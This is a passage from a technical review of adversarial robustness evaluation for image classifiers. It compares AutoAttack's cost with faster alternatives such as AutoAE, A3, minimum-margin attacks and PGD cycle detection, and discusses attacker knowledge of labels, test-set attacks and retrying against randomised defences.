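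On any one network, the number of passes is a good guide to running time. Square Attack uses only forward passes, which took 5% to 21% less time on average than APGD-CE's passes.

Evaluating a larger network can take a day. A complete run on one CIFAR-10 network took 23.5 hours: half an hour for APGD-CE, 3.5 hours for targeted APGD-DLR, 6.3 hours for FAB and 13.2 hours for Square Attack. The two APGD attacks lowered accuracy from 93.27% to 71.08%. In the remaining 19.5 hours, FAB fooled the network on one more image and Square Attack on none, leaving robust accuracy at 71.07%.

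### Shortcuts and their effect on the score

Researchers without enough compute for the standard version use fewer images or iterations, leave out some attacks, or run PGD instead. The table gives estimates of the number of queries for the example network with 67.8% robust accuracy, calculated from the counts above.

| Protocol | Passes |
|---|---|
| Standard version, 10,000 images | 67 million |
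| Without FAB | 48 million |
| 40 iterations per run instead of 100 | 47 million |
| 2,500 images | 17 million |
| Only the two APGD attacks | 14 million |
| 2,500 images, 40 iterations, without FAB | 10 million |
| 1,000 images | 7 million |
| 40-step PGD | 0.8 million |

Testing fewer images adds sampling error but doesn't bias the score. If the network scores 67.8% on the full test set, a random sample of 2,500 images will give a score within 1.6 points of that about 95% of the time. For 1,000 images the margin is 2.7 points, and for 64 images it is more than 11.

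*Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) uses 24 random subsets of 64 CIFAR-10 images each. If the subsets don't overlap, that makes 1,536 images, which gives the overall score a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

Real results can differ even more. Croce and Hein measured 27.6% robust accuracy for an ImageNet network by Engstrom and colleagues, using 1,000 images. *Adversarial Frontiers* reports 32.2% for what appears to be the same network at the same limit, also on 1,000 images. The gap is most likely due to different image samples. Sampling error matters less when researchers compare two networks on the same images, because an unusually easy sample raises both scores.

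Running fewer iterations can weaken the attacks but not strengthen them, except by chance, so it tends to raise the score. In a run of 40 iterations, APGD's exploratory first stage lasts 9 iterations instead of 22.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves out FAB, skips three quarters of the CIFAR test images, and cuts each run to 40 iterations. If its other settings are the standard ones, an image that withstands every attack takes 5,800 passes, most of them in Square Attack. Its scores are slightly higher than RobustBench's (74.1% versus 73.71% for the CIFAR-10 leader), which the paper attributes to borderline images that the attack fails to break in fewer steps.

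On ImageNet, however, the same paper reports 58.3% for the leading network, 1.4 points below RobustBench's figure. Its 5,000 ImageNet images are probably not the ones RobustBench uses, and the sampling error seems to have outweighed the effect of the weaker attack. The paper argues that comparisons between its own models remain fair because it tests them all with the same settings. That is reasonable for similar networks, but a network that takes more iterations to break gains more from a shortened attack.

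The effect of leaving out attacks depends on the model. Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two APGD attacks on ordinary robust models, and all four attacks when an evaluator suspects masked gradients. Running only the APGD attacks would have cut the average on WideResNet-28-10 from 6,683 passes to 1,440 without changing the score, but it would have raised the k-winners-take-all network's score by almost ten points. An evaluator may not suspect masked gradients until Square Attack succeeds where APGD failed.

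In Croce and Hein's tests of older defences, leaving out FAB could have raised the bilateral adversarial training model's robust accuracy by up to 2.8 points from 26.93%. Leaving out Square Attack could have raised the robust accuracy of an MNIST network by Jang and colleagues by up to 5.6 points from 87.99%. These are upper limits, because the remaining attacks together may have broken more images than the best of them did alone.

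PGD makes sense when researchers need to compare many networks. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on many datasets to learn how robustness grows with scale. They compared these networks using 40 steps of PGD on the CW loss, which takes 80 passes per image, and used AutoAttack for their main results. They note that these PGD accuracies tend to be about 1% higher than AutoAttack's. That figure applies to adversarially trained networks, not to ones that mask their gradients.

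### The evaluator's cost and the attacker's cost

A real attacker may need far fewer passes than the evaluation's 67 million. An evaluator has to find what share of a whole test set survives, and uses nearly all the passes on images that no attack breaks. An attacker may need only one success, can choose an easy image, and can stop as soon as the model makes a mistake. If the attacker has the network's weights and APGD-CE works, the attack takes 200 passes. In Melis and colleagues' tests on WideResNet-28-10, that took about 0.07 seconds of computing time per image.

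An attacker who can only send images to a remote service could run only one of the four attacks directly against it, Square Attack, and only if the service returns a score for each class. Square Attack may need up to 5,000 requests for one image. The evaluator's own graphics card can do 5,000 forward passes in less than two seconds if it processes many images at once. At one request per second, the remote attacker would need 83 minutes, and the service's operator could charge for the requests, limit them or block the account.

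"Query" can also mean different things in the two settings. *Adversarial Frontiers* counts both forward and backward passes, while a remote service would count only the images it receives. An APGD-CE run makes 200 passes on about 100 versions of the image, so it would be about 100 queries by the service's count.

Some researchers treat heavy computation as part of a defence. *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* tries to make attacks take longer. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) studies models that classify an image from the weights of a small network fitted to it, and presents the extra computation as a burden on attackers. On an NVIDIA RTX 2080 card, APGD-CE took 10 seconds per image against such a model, and all four attacks together took 427 seconds.

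This running time is a bigger problem for evaluators than for attackers. At 427 seconds each, 10,000 surviving images would take 49 days on one card, while an attacker targeting a single image would need about seven minutes. The delay could deter someone who wants to alter images in bulk, but it offers little protection for a single valuable target. It also gives evaluators a reason to test fewer images, which makes the reported score less certain.

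## Can a reliable answer be had for fewer queries?

On adversarially trained networks, several methods come within about 0.2 percentage points of AutoAttack's score, or go below it, with a tenth to a quarter of the computation. Much of the computation can be saved because FAB and Square Attack use most of AutoAttack's passes but rarely break anything on these networks. None of these faster methods includes a gradient-free attack, so they all lose some protection against masked gradients.

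### Running only the first two attacks

The simplest way to use fewer queries is to stop after APGD-CE and targeted APGD-DLR, as Melis and colleagues recommend for ordinary robust models. Their l2 results support this even more clearly than their l-infinity results. At a limit of 0.5, the two APGD attacks gave the same robust accuracy as all four attacks on each of three networks (82.8%, 65.8% and 71.5%). On the first network, the two attacks took 1,709 passes per image, compared with 8,112 for all four.

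This shortcut doesn't change the attacks, so an evaluator who later needs the official score can run FAB and Square Attack on the surviving images without repeating any work.

### AutoAE: letting a program choose the attacks

Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's four attacks by hand. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, hand the choice to a program called AutoAE. It builds an ensemble E from a pool of existing attacks as follows:

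1. Start with no attacks in E.
2. For every attack a in the pool and every permitted number of iterations t, compute the gain per iteration, ( Q(E + (a, t)) − Q(E) ) / t, where Q is the share of images that at least one attack in the ensemble breaks.
3. Add the attack and length with the largest gain.
4. Repeat until no addition breaks another image, or until the next one would take the total above 1,000 iterations.
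5. If the same attack appears more than once, keep only its longest run.

Suppose one attack breaks 320 of 1,000 images in 32 iterations and another breaks 450 in 150 iterations. The first breaks 10 images per iteration and the second 3, so AutoAE adds the first. If the second attack breaks 150 of the remaining images, its gain is now 1 image per iteration, which AutoAE compares with the gains of the other attacks in the pool.

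Adding an attack never weakens the ensemble, but each addition helps less as the ensemble grows. Liu, Peng and Tang use these two properties to prove that AutoAE's ensemble breaks at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as many images as the best ensemble of the same total length. This guarantee is loose: if the best ensemble broke 40% of images, AutoAE's could break only about 25% and still satisfy it. The guarantee also covers only the network and images used to build the ensemble, so evidence that AutoAE works on others has to come from experiments.

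The pool contained l-infinity and l2 versions of APGD-CE, APGD-DLR, FAB, MultiTargeted and an attack with the CW loss, plus one more l2 attack. Liu, Peng and Tang built one ensemble for each norm, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and two older adversarially trained networks, ranked 49th and 14th on their RobustBench lists. The l2 ensemble consists of APGD-CE, APGD-DLR and MultiTargeted, and the l-infinity ensemble adds a fourth attack to these three.

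Each iteration takes two passes, so the limit of 1,000 iterations allows about 2,000 passes for an image that survives, compared with 9,727 under AutoAttack. Liu, Peng and Tang then ran the two ensembles, unchanged, on 45 leading RobustBench defences. Robust accuracy was lower than under AutoAttack on 34 and equal on the other 11. The median difference was less than 0.06 points on the 20 CIFAR-10 networks with an l-infinity limit. On the five ImageNet networks, robust accuracy was 0.18 to 1.44 points lower.

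Two of the reported results need confirmation. On an l2 network by Rice and colleagues, the reported robust accuracy is 64.40% under AutoAE and 67.68% under AutoAttack, but 67.64% under another strong attack, described below. Liu, Peng and Tang also built an ensemble for the leading CIFAR-10 network of the time and report 46.3% robust accuracy, 20 points below the result from their general ensemble. Such a large drop from recombining standard gradient attacks would be extraordinary on an adversarially trained network.

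### Adaptive Auto Attack: learning where to start

Adaptive Auto Attack (A3) runs one kind of gradient attack many times and uses the early runs to choose better starting points for later ones. Despite its name, it is not an adaptive attack in the usual sense of one redesigned for each defence. Liu, Cheng and colleagues built it on an earlier method, output diversified initialisation (ODI), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022).

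ODI gives each class a random weight between −1 and 1. It then takes a few gradient steps that increase the weighted sum of the logits and starts the real attack from the resulting point. If "cat" has a weight of −0.9 and "dog" a weight of 0.8, the first steps lower the cat logit and raise the dog logit. Each restart draws new weights, so the attack begins from very different places.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues recorded which weights led to successful attacks on 11 defended networks and found a consistent pattern for each network. On most of them, successful starts tended to lower the correct class's score and raise the score of the class the network eventually chose. On a few, they raised both scores. On one network, they raised the correct class's score and lowered the other, the opposite of what an attacker would expect. The researchers suspect that the unusual networks mask their gradients.

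A3 therefore chooses all the weights at random only in its first run. It then adds up each class's weights across the successful attacks and records the sign of each total. In later runs, it draws the correct class's weight mostly from values with the same sign as its total, gives one randomly chosen wrong class a weight of 0.8 or −0.8 to match the sign of that class's total, and leaves the other weights random.

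Liu, Cheng and colleagues also reversed the learned directions to check that they mattered. On the adversarial interpolation network, robust accuracy after 150 iterations was 40.01% with learned directions, 42.52% with random ones and 55.47% with reversed ones. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, learned directions lowered robust accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 points more than random ones did.

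A3's second idea is to stop attacking images that look hard to break. Before each restart, it ranks the images by the CW loss, which is higher the closer the model is to a mistake, and discards those with the lowest values. The discarded share starts at zero for the first run, rises by 10 percentage points per run to 90%, then rises more slowly to 97%. Runs also grow from 25 iterations to 50, so A3 spends more iterations on each image that remains.

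The table compares A3 with AutoAttack, and with AutoAE where Liu, Peng and Tang tested the same network. Pass counts are in millions and cover the whole test. The limits are l-infinity unless marked otherwise.

| Network | AutoAttack | AutoAE | A3 | AutoAttack passes | A3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 65.88% | 65.83% | 65.78% | 64.1 | 6.7 |
| Carmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 59.53% | 59.38% | 59.42% | 58.8 | 6.1 |
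| Geometry-aware training, CIFAR-10 | 59.64% | 59.18% | 59.53% | 58.8 | 6.1 |
| Rice and colleagues, CIFAR-10, l2 | 67.68% | 64.40% | 67.64% | 66.5 | 6.9 |
| Gowal and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 36.88% | 36.86% | 36.86% | 37.3 | 3.8 |
| Salman and colleagues, ImageNet | 38.14% | 37.96% | 38.12% | 19.0 | 4.0 |
| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 36.62% | not tested | 36.31% | 38.2 | 16.5 |
| Adversarial interpolation, CIFAR-10 | 36.45% | not tested | 36.21% | 38.5 | 16.7 |
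| Manifold regularisation, CIFAR-10 | 1.35% | not tested | 0.89% | 5.4 | 3.3 |

A3 used the same settings throughout and gave a lower score than AutoAttack on all 47 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks in the main comparison, by about 0.1 points on average. On the ordinary CIFAR networks in the table, it needed about a tenth as many passes as AutoAttack. The saving was smaller on three defences that probably mask their gradients, where a careful test matters most. AutoAttack needed about 2.3 times as many passes as A3 on feature scattering and adversarial interpolation, and 1.6 times as many on manifold regularisation.

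### The risk in dropping images

A3 counts every image it drops as robust. This never produces a false success for the attacker, but it can overstate the model's robustness, because a longer attack might have broken some of those images.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues justify the rule with an experiment on five defences. They attacked every image for up to 2,000 iterations, marked those that eventually broke, then tracked their losses through a second attack. The marked images ranked in the top 60% by loss after 100 iterations and rose to the top 5% or higher with more iterations. This supports dropping few images at first and more later.

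The experiment counts an image as breakable only if this particular gradient attack breaks it within 2,000 iterations. An image that only Square Attack could break would therefore count as hard, and A3's dropping it would count as correct. All five defences were also versions of adversarial training, so the experiment doesn't test the rule on networks whose loss is a misleading measure of how close an image is to breaking.

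Another weakness is that A3 drops a set share of images, regardless of their actual losses. If every image on a network would break after 1,000 iterations but very few would break sooner, A3 would abandon most of the test set before it got that far. The good results on feature scattering show that this doesn't happen on every difficult network, but it could still happen on others.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, show that a short attack can be a poor guide to the result of a longer one. They tested 42 ordinary pretrained image networks with 10 and 200 steps of PGD under a small l2 limit. Of the images it classified correctly before the attack, one vision transformer still got 60.1% right after 10 steps but only 8.4% after 200, while another network dropped only 2.0 points. Across all 42 networks, the share of images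 that survived the short attack had a rank correlation of −0.006 with the drop between 10 and 200 steps, so it did not help predict which networks would drop most.

A different measurement from the same short attack worked much better. Huang and colleagues call it drift:

drift = (D_PGD − D_one-step) / L.

Here D is how much an attack reduces the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class, and L is the reduction predicted by a linear approximation at the original image. High drift means that ten steps achieved much more than one, which suggests that further steps could achieve even more. The median drift of a network's images had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the network's later loss.

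The same distinction applies to single images. On one network, Huang and colleagues selected images that the short attack had left in broadly similar positions. Of those with low drift, 91.7% survived 200 steps, compared with 33.3% of a group with high drift and an unusually weak first step. A rule based only on the current loss would treat many of these images alike. The figures suggest that a rule for dropping images should take into account how fast the loss is rising as well as its level. They may not carry over to the defences on which A3 did well, because these networks had no adversarial training.

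Drift could also help evaluators decide which networks to test fully. Increasing the attack from 10 to 200 steps raised computing time for the 42 networks from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours. Seventeen of them lost at least 20 points under the longer attack. If an evaluator had enough compute to retest only 11 networks, choosing those with the highest drift would have found 11 of the 17, compared with 5 if the choice were based on the highest short-run survival.

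### The minimum-margin attack

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, keep the targeted part of AutoAttack and reduce the number of targets. For each target class t, their attack maximises

z_t − z_y,

the target's logit minus the correct one. This is the numerator of targeted DLR without the denominator. Multiplying all logits by a positive constant doesn't change the sign of this gradient, so an l-infinity attack doesn't need DLR's protection against rescaling. In a test with 20 steps of PGD on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the plain difference left 5,219 images misclassified and targeted DLR left 5,078.

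The attack targets the wrong classes in order of their probability on the unaltered image, starting with the most probable and moving to the next only if that fails. It shrinks the step size by APGD's rules but omits APGD's momentum.

Gao and colleagues found that attacking only the three wrong classes the model rated most likely worked nearly as well as attacking every wrong class. On CIFAR-10, it achieved 99.13% of the success of attacking all nine, in about a third of the time. On CIFAR-100, it achieved 99.49% of the success of attacking all 99, in about 3% of the time.

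The MM attack has several versions. MM3 uses three targets and 20 iterations per target, and MM+ uses nine targets and 100 iterations. The table gives robust accuracy and running time on four adversarially trained networks. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Network | AutoAttack | MM3 | MM+ | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 46.12%, 5,970 s | 46.69%, 126 s | 46.11%, 1,421 s | 51.14%, 60 s |
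| WideResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 49.82%, 40,178 s | 50.26%, 796 s | 49.82%, 10,773 s | 53.70%, 416 s |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 22.53%, 2,967 s | 22.98%, 91 s | 22.53%, 746 s | 26.45%, 60 s |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 47.36%, 25,116 s | 49.15%, 332 s | 47.29%, 4,431 s | 57.68%, 166 s |

Gao and colleagues claim that their attack, MM3, achieves "comparable performance" in 3% of AutoAttack's running time, but they base that figure on a version of AutoAttack that uses untargeted APGD-DLR and FAB. Against the standard version, MM3 takes between 1% and 3% of the time, but its scores are 0.4 to 0.6 points higher on three networks and 1.8 points higher on SVHN. Differences of that size could change a ranking.

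MM3 is a much better choice than PGD for repeated checks during training, because it removes most of PGD's error and takes only about twice as long. For a final evaluation, MM+ is more convincing. It comes within 0.07 points of AutoAttack in roughly a quarter of the time or less.

### Stopping PGD when it goes round in circles

Cycle detection saves time without changing an attack's result. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) applies it to PGD with an l-infinity limit and a fixed step size.

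PGD's next point depends only on its current point, so if it returns to an earlier point, it will repeat the same moves forever. The program has already checked every point on that loop, and the model classified all of them correctly. More iterations can't succeed, so the program stops and counts the image as a survivor, as it would have after the full run.

Such loops are common because the attack has few options for each pixel value. If it starts from the original image and moves in steps of ε/4, it can change each value only by one of the nine multiples of ε/4 from −ε to ε. Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel value rises by 0.9ε. At 0.75ε the gradient is positive, so the attack moves up to ε. There the gradient is negative, so it moves back to 0.75ε. The attack is in a loop once every pixel value either stays the same or alternates in this way. Longer loops also occur.

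The program stores a short numerical fingerprint, or hash, of each altered image instead of the image itself, and checks for repeats. Two different images could share a hash and end the run too soon, but this is extremely unlikely.

Doldo and colleagues tested 12 robust networks with up to 1,000 iterations per image. Robust accuracy was identical with and without cycle detection on every network. Cycle detection saved between 1.7% and 96.4% of the iterations. It saved more than 90% on seven networks, but less than 2% on two CIFAR-100 networks, where the extra checks made the test very slightly slower. The next table gives three examples, with AutoAttack's scores for comparison.

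| Network | PGD iterations | With cycle detection | PGD score | AutoAttack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 6.21 million | 3.37 million | 62.01% | 59.53% |
| XCiT-L12, CIFAR-10 | 5.92 million | 0.27 million | 59.05% | 58.0% (1,000 images) |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 4.83 million | 0.18 million | 48.19% | 42.66% |

On Carmon and colleagues' network, PGD with cycle detection takes 3.37 million iterations, or about 6.7 million passes, compared with 58.8 million passes for AutoAttack. Cycle detection speeds up PGD without making it a stronger attack, so PGD with cross-entropy still overestimates robustness, by 5.5 points on the CIFAR-100 network. The gap is usually smaller on ImageNet, where four of the five PGD scores were within a point of RobustBench's.

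Doldo and colleagues argue that PGD often beats APGD, but some of the accuracies they report under APGD are 8 to 10 points higher than others have measured, which suggests a problem with those runs. They report 69.35% for Carmon and colleagues' network after 500 iterations of APGD-CE, while Croce and Hein measured 61.74% after 100. For XCiT-L12 they report 70.09%, while Melis and colleagues found about 60%.

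The method doesn't transfer directly to APGD, whose next update also depends on the previous one and on a changing step size. Doldo and colleagues suggest running fast PGD first, then running slower attacks only on the images that survive. That would save AutoAttack very few queries, because the images that break early already account for only a small share of them.

### What each method gives up

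| Method | Cost compared with AutoAttack | Score compared with AutoAttack | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two attacks only | About a fifth | Within 0.2 points | AutoAttack's own |
| AutoAE | About a fifth for a surviving image | Equal or lower | Fixed, if everyone uses the same ensemble |
| A3 | About a tenth on CIFAR | About 0.1 points lower | Fixed, but starting directions vary by network |
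| MM+ | A quarter or less | Within 0.1 points | Fixed |
| MM3 | 1% to 3% | 0.4 to 1.8 points higher | Fixed |
| PGD with cycle detection | 1% to 12% on the three networks above | 1 to 5.5 points higher | User chooses the step size |

These figures are for networks with sound gradients. On a network that masks its gradients, such as k-winners-take-all, a method without a gradient-free attack could misjudge robustness by a wide margin. Square Attack accounts for about half the queries used on an image that survives every attack, so a method that keeps it for every image can't cut queries tenfold.

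Evaluators could restore most of the protection by running Square Attack on a random sample of survivors. A sample of 500 images takes at most 2.5 million passes. If Square Attack could break 1% of all survivors, the sample would contain at least one breakable image more than 99% of the time, and the evaluator would then know to run the full test.

Fixed settings also don't always make results comparable. AutoAE's rule produces a different ensemble if someone changes the pool, the network or the training images, so two laboratories that each build their own won't have a common test. A3's result for one image depends on the others, because the program ranks them against each other before dropping any. An image that A3 breaks in a test of 10,000 might survive in a test of 1,000. *Adversarial Frontiers* limits queries more directly, by capping its ensembles at 4,000 to 12,000, but they search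 for the smallest successful change instead of testing one fixed limit on its size.

The hardest part of replacing AutoAttack is keeping new scores comparable with past ones. Even a stronger attack creates this problem. A network tested with A3 would look slightly worse than an identical one tested with AutoAttack, by 0.1 points on average, which is about the gap between the top two ImageNet entries on RobustBench. This may explain why Pan and Yao, whose benchmark is about more efficient training, still evaluate every method with AutoAttack.

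Researchers who shorten AutoAttack themselves also can no longer compare their results with standard ones, and other papers can adopt their changes. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, for example, took its 40-iteration runs and its omission of FAB from code released by Bartoldson and colleagues.

Low robust accuracy under MM3 or A3, which use fewer queries than AutoAttack, is enough to reject a defence. If the accuracy is high, the full AutoAttack test is worth running.

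## Should the test assume that the attacker knows which inputs are misclassified?

AutoAttack counts an attack as successful if the model already misclassifies the original image. Its score therefore describes an attacker who knows which images to leave unchanged. An attacker who has the model and the correct labels can identify these images by comparing the model's predictions with the labels. The dispute is over whether the test should assume that the attacker has the labels, since some attackers do and others don't.

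The dispute is older than AutoAttack and applies to adversarial testing in general. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticises AutoAttack itself, but for a different reason, which is that simple detectors can spot its altered images at the usual limit of 8/255.

### What the test takes as known

The standard version of AutoAttack relies on four pieces of information:

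- the model's weights, and so its logits for any input
- the true label of every test image
- which unaltered images the model misclassifies
- which of the four attacks worked on each image.

If the model is fixed and deterministic, anyone with the weights and the labels can work out which inputs it misclassifies. The attacker runs the model on each image and compares its answer with the true label. After running the four attacks, the attacker makes the same comparison for each altered image and submits one that the model gets wrong. The per-input worst case therefore gives this attacker only information they could compute themselves in a few minutes.

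Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, make a similar point in a theoretical setting. Their attacker knows the true labels and the training algorithm, but can learn about the model only by querying it. If the attacker also knew the training data, and training involved no randomness, the attacker could rebuild the model without any queries and check every point within ε of an input for a mistake.

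Knowing the true labels makes a difference to an attacker only on images that the model already misclassifies. When the model classifies an image correctly, its prediction f(x) equals the label y, so an attacker who has the weights but not the labels can use f(x) in place of y and run all four attacks unchanged. When the model misclassifies an image, an attacker with the labels leaves it alone, but one without them tries to change the model's answer and may correct it.

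The definition of true robust accuracy doesn't depend on what an attacker knows, and it counts a misclassified image as a failure. The attacker's knowledge matters when someone uses the score to predict how often a real attacker would succeed.

### An interceptor without the labels

*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) describes two ways to attack a classifier with digital inputs. In one, the attacker supplies the input and can choose an image from a private collection with known labels. In the other, an honest person sends the image and the attacker intercepts it as a "man in the middle".

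Miller and colleagues object that all work on such attacks assumes the attacker knows the true label, although an attacker who intercepts an input may not. That attacker can still make the model change its answer, but might turn a wrong answer into a right one. Miller and colleagues expect this to be relatively common where classifiers often confuse certain classes. *When Not to Classify* (2017) expresses the same reservation in a footnote, after describing an attacker who uses labelled images to confirm each mistake.

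In a hypothetical test of 1,000 images, a model classifies 900 correctly. The attack makes it misclassify 300 of those. It also changes the answer on 70 of the 100 images the model had already misclassified, correcting 40 and changing 30 to a different wrong answer.

An attacker with the labels leaves the 100 misclassified images alone, so the model is right on 600 images and its robust accuracy is 60%. An interceptor without the labels alters everything, so the model is right on 640 images and its accuracy is 64%. In general,

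accuracy against the interceptor = R + c(1 − C),

where R is robust accuracy, C is clean accuracy and c is the share of the model's original mistakes that the attack corrects.

The difference can't exceed the model's clean error, 1 − C. For the leading networks on RobustBench, that error is 6.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under the l-infinity limit, 21.4 on ImageNet and 24.8 on CIFAR-100. If the attack corrected 40% of the original mistakes, as in the example, the leading ImageNet network would score 68.2% instead of 59.7%. The true share could be higher or lower. Gradient attacks tend to push an image towards the class closest to replacing the model's current answer, and for a misclassified image that is often the correct class.

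This objection has limits. In the example, an interceptor without labels still raises the number of errors from 100 to 360, only a tenth fewer than the 400 possible with labels. Many interceptors could also find the label by looking at the picture, or estimate it with a second model. An interceptor who wants one particular answer, such as "authorised", can aim for it without knowing the right answer. Miller and colleagues themselves note that standard encryption would defeat an interceptor.

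AutoAttack's attacker combines the two kinds. It has to work with whatever images arrive, as an interceptor does, but it knows their labels, as a source would. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found the same arrangement in nearly every paper they surveyed on defences against small alterations, with the attacker receiving a randomly drawn image and being allowed to change it by up to ε. AutoAttack is therefore a somewhat harsh test of a defence against an interceptor, but a lenient test of a defence against a source, who could choose the easiest image.

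Evaluators could measure the interceptor's success directly, because they can use labels that the simulated attacker never sees. *Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls* (2018) doesn't do this. It describes an attacker who picks inputs the model is probably getting wrong, but leaves out the results on the grounds that the attacker doesn't know the true labels.

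### One known mistake, submitted repeatedly

The usual argument for assuming a knowledgeable attacker is that a defence shouldn't depend on secrecy. Weights leak, attackers can train similar models, and a company may sell its classifier to attackers as well as ordinary customers. A model that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand a less informed one working under the same limits.

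The "test set attack" gives a more specific reason to count existing mistakes against the model. Gilmer and colleagues describe an attacker who submits unaltered images and hopes the model gets one wrong. They point out that every defence they surveyed is vulnerable to this, since each has some clean error. Many defences increase clean error, which makes them more vulnerable to this attack than an undefended model.

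Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, works out what happens if the attacker then submits the same mistake repeatedly. With a clean error rate of r, the attacker needs 1/r attempts on average to find a mistake. Over m submissions the error rate is then about

(m − 1/r) / m.

For a CIFAR-10 model with 2% clean error, an attacker needs about 50 attempts to find an input that the model misclassifies. If the attacker resubmits that input for the rest of 10,000 submissions, the model gets about 99.5% of them wrong. The model's clean error would have to be about 0.01% to limit this to 5%.

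The same calculation for three CIFAR-10 networks shows how little robust accuracy helps against this attack.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average attempts to find a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network tested by Salvatore and colleagues | 94.78% | 0% | 19 |
| RobustBench's l-infinity leader | 93.68% | 73.71% | 16 |
| Adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 44.04% | 8 |

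An attacker can find out which unaltered images the model misclassifies by comparing its answers with the true labels, without needing the weights. An attacker who does have the weights can search for a mistake in private and succeed on the first live submission. It is therefore realistic to assume that anyone who can choose the input knows which images are misclassified, and this knowledge can be more useful than the ability to alter images.

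A model could refuse to answer when it receives the same input twice. Goodfellow uses this as a toy example of a defence that changes while the model is in use. It stops an attacker from resubmitting one misclassified input, but an attacker with the weights can collect thousands of different ones in advance and submit each once. It would also turn away honest users who send the same input, such as two people who receive the same email and ask whether it is spam.

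Whether the test set attack is a real danger depends on the application. Goodfellow considers an attacker who uploads fake images from anonymous accounts to see which ones a detector misses. The attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails and can use any damaging image that gets through. At the entrance to a guarded building, the attacker has to use a particular face and may be arrested after one failure. The error rate on altered images of randomly chosen people is useful in that case because it estimates what share of people could get in with the right disguise.

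The attack is also weaker when the attacker needs one specific wrong answer. Goodfellow makes a rough estimate by dividing r by the number of classes, which raises the average number of attempts for the 2% model from 50 to 500. For speech recognition, where the output can be any sentence, the attack is no longer very effective.

### Retrying against a randomised model

A randomised model can make different mistakes on each run, so the attacker can't know in advance whether it will misclassify an image. This uncertainty matters less if the attacker can try again, because they don't need to know which attempt will work.

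Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this effect of repeated attempts the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until they get what they want. If the model classifies an image correctly with probability p on each independent run, it is right on all N runs with probability p^N.

| Chance of a correct answer on one run | Right 10 times in a row | Right 100 times in a row |
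|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 0.6% |
| 88% | 27.9% | 0.0003% |

A deterministic model gives the same answer every time, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting an image. Randomised smoothing is a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. Lucas and colleagues compared it with a version that always adds the same noise. When the attacker could try repeatedly, the randomised version was less robust, even with 100 copies per vote, the number used in the original work.

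Lucas and colleagues also applied AutoAttack's APGD to DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to each image and then cleans the image with a diffusion model. Robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise on every run, 83% when the defence alternated between two fixed noise patterns, and 67% when it always used the same pattern. They conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from removing the noise rather than from the randomness.

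Randomness still appears to add 21 points, but part of that may come from APGD's difficulty with noisy gradients. The 88% also doesn't show how DiffPure would do against repeated attempts. If it always classified the same 88% of images correctly, retries would change nothing. If it classified every image correctly 88% of the time, about 28% of images would be classified correctly in all ten of ten attempts. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to run the model many times on each altered image and report the results per image.

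Goodfellow reaches a similar conclusion about randomness. If the correct class is not the model's most probable answer for some image, an attacker who keeps submitting that image will cause an error at least half the time.

### What each kind of information is worth

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, propose a way to compare attackers who know different things. They sort information into four categories: the model, the data, the training process and any extra defence. Within each category, one piece of information ranks above another if an attacker could efficiently work out the second from the first. For example, the model's weights rank above its scores because anyone with the weights can compute the scores, and the scores rank above the predicted label.

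Every attack in this framework that starts from an existing image receives the image's true label, so the framework doesn't treat knowledge of the label as something that varies between attackers. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and found the same implicit assumption. Researchers test these attacks on images that the model classifies correctly, so the attacks never start from a misclassified image that they might accidentally correct.

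Fenaux and Kerschbaum compiled published results to estimate how much the other kinds of information help an attacker. The table shows error rates under attack for undefended ImageNet networks, which misclassify about a quarter of images without any attack. It omits one weak attack that they set aside because it had too few results.

| What the attacker has | Error rate under attack |
|---|---|
| Training data and training method, but no access to the model | 72.4% to 93.5% |
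| The model's predicted labels | 99.5% |
| The model's scores | 98.5% |
| The model's weights | 97.1% to 100% |

The attacks used different norms and limits, so small differences between their results mean little. But on undefended networks, an attacker who sees only the predicted labels can cause almost as many errors as possible. An attacker with no access at all can come fairly close with a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute model and trying its adversarial examples on the real one.

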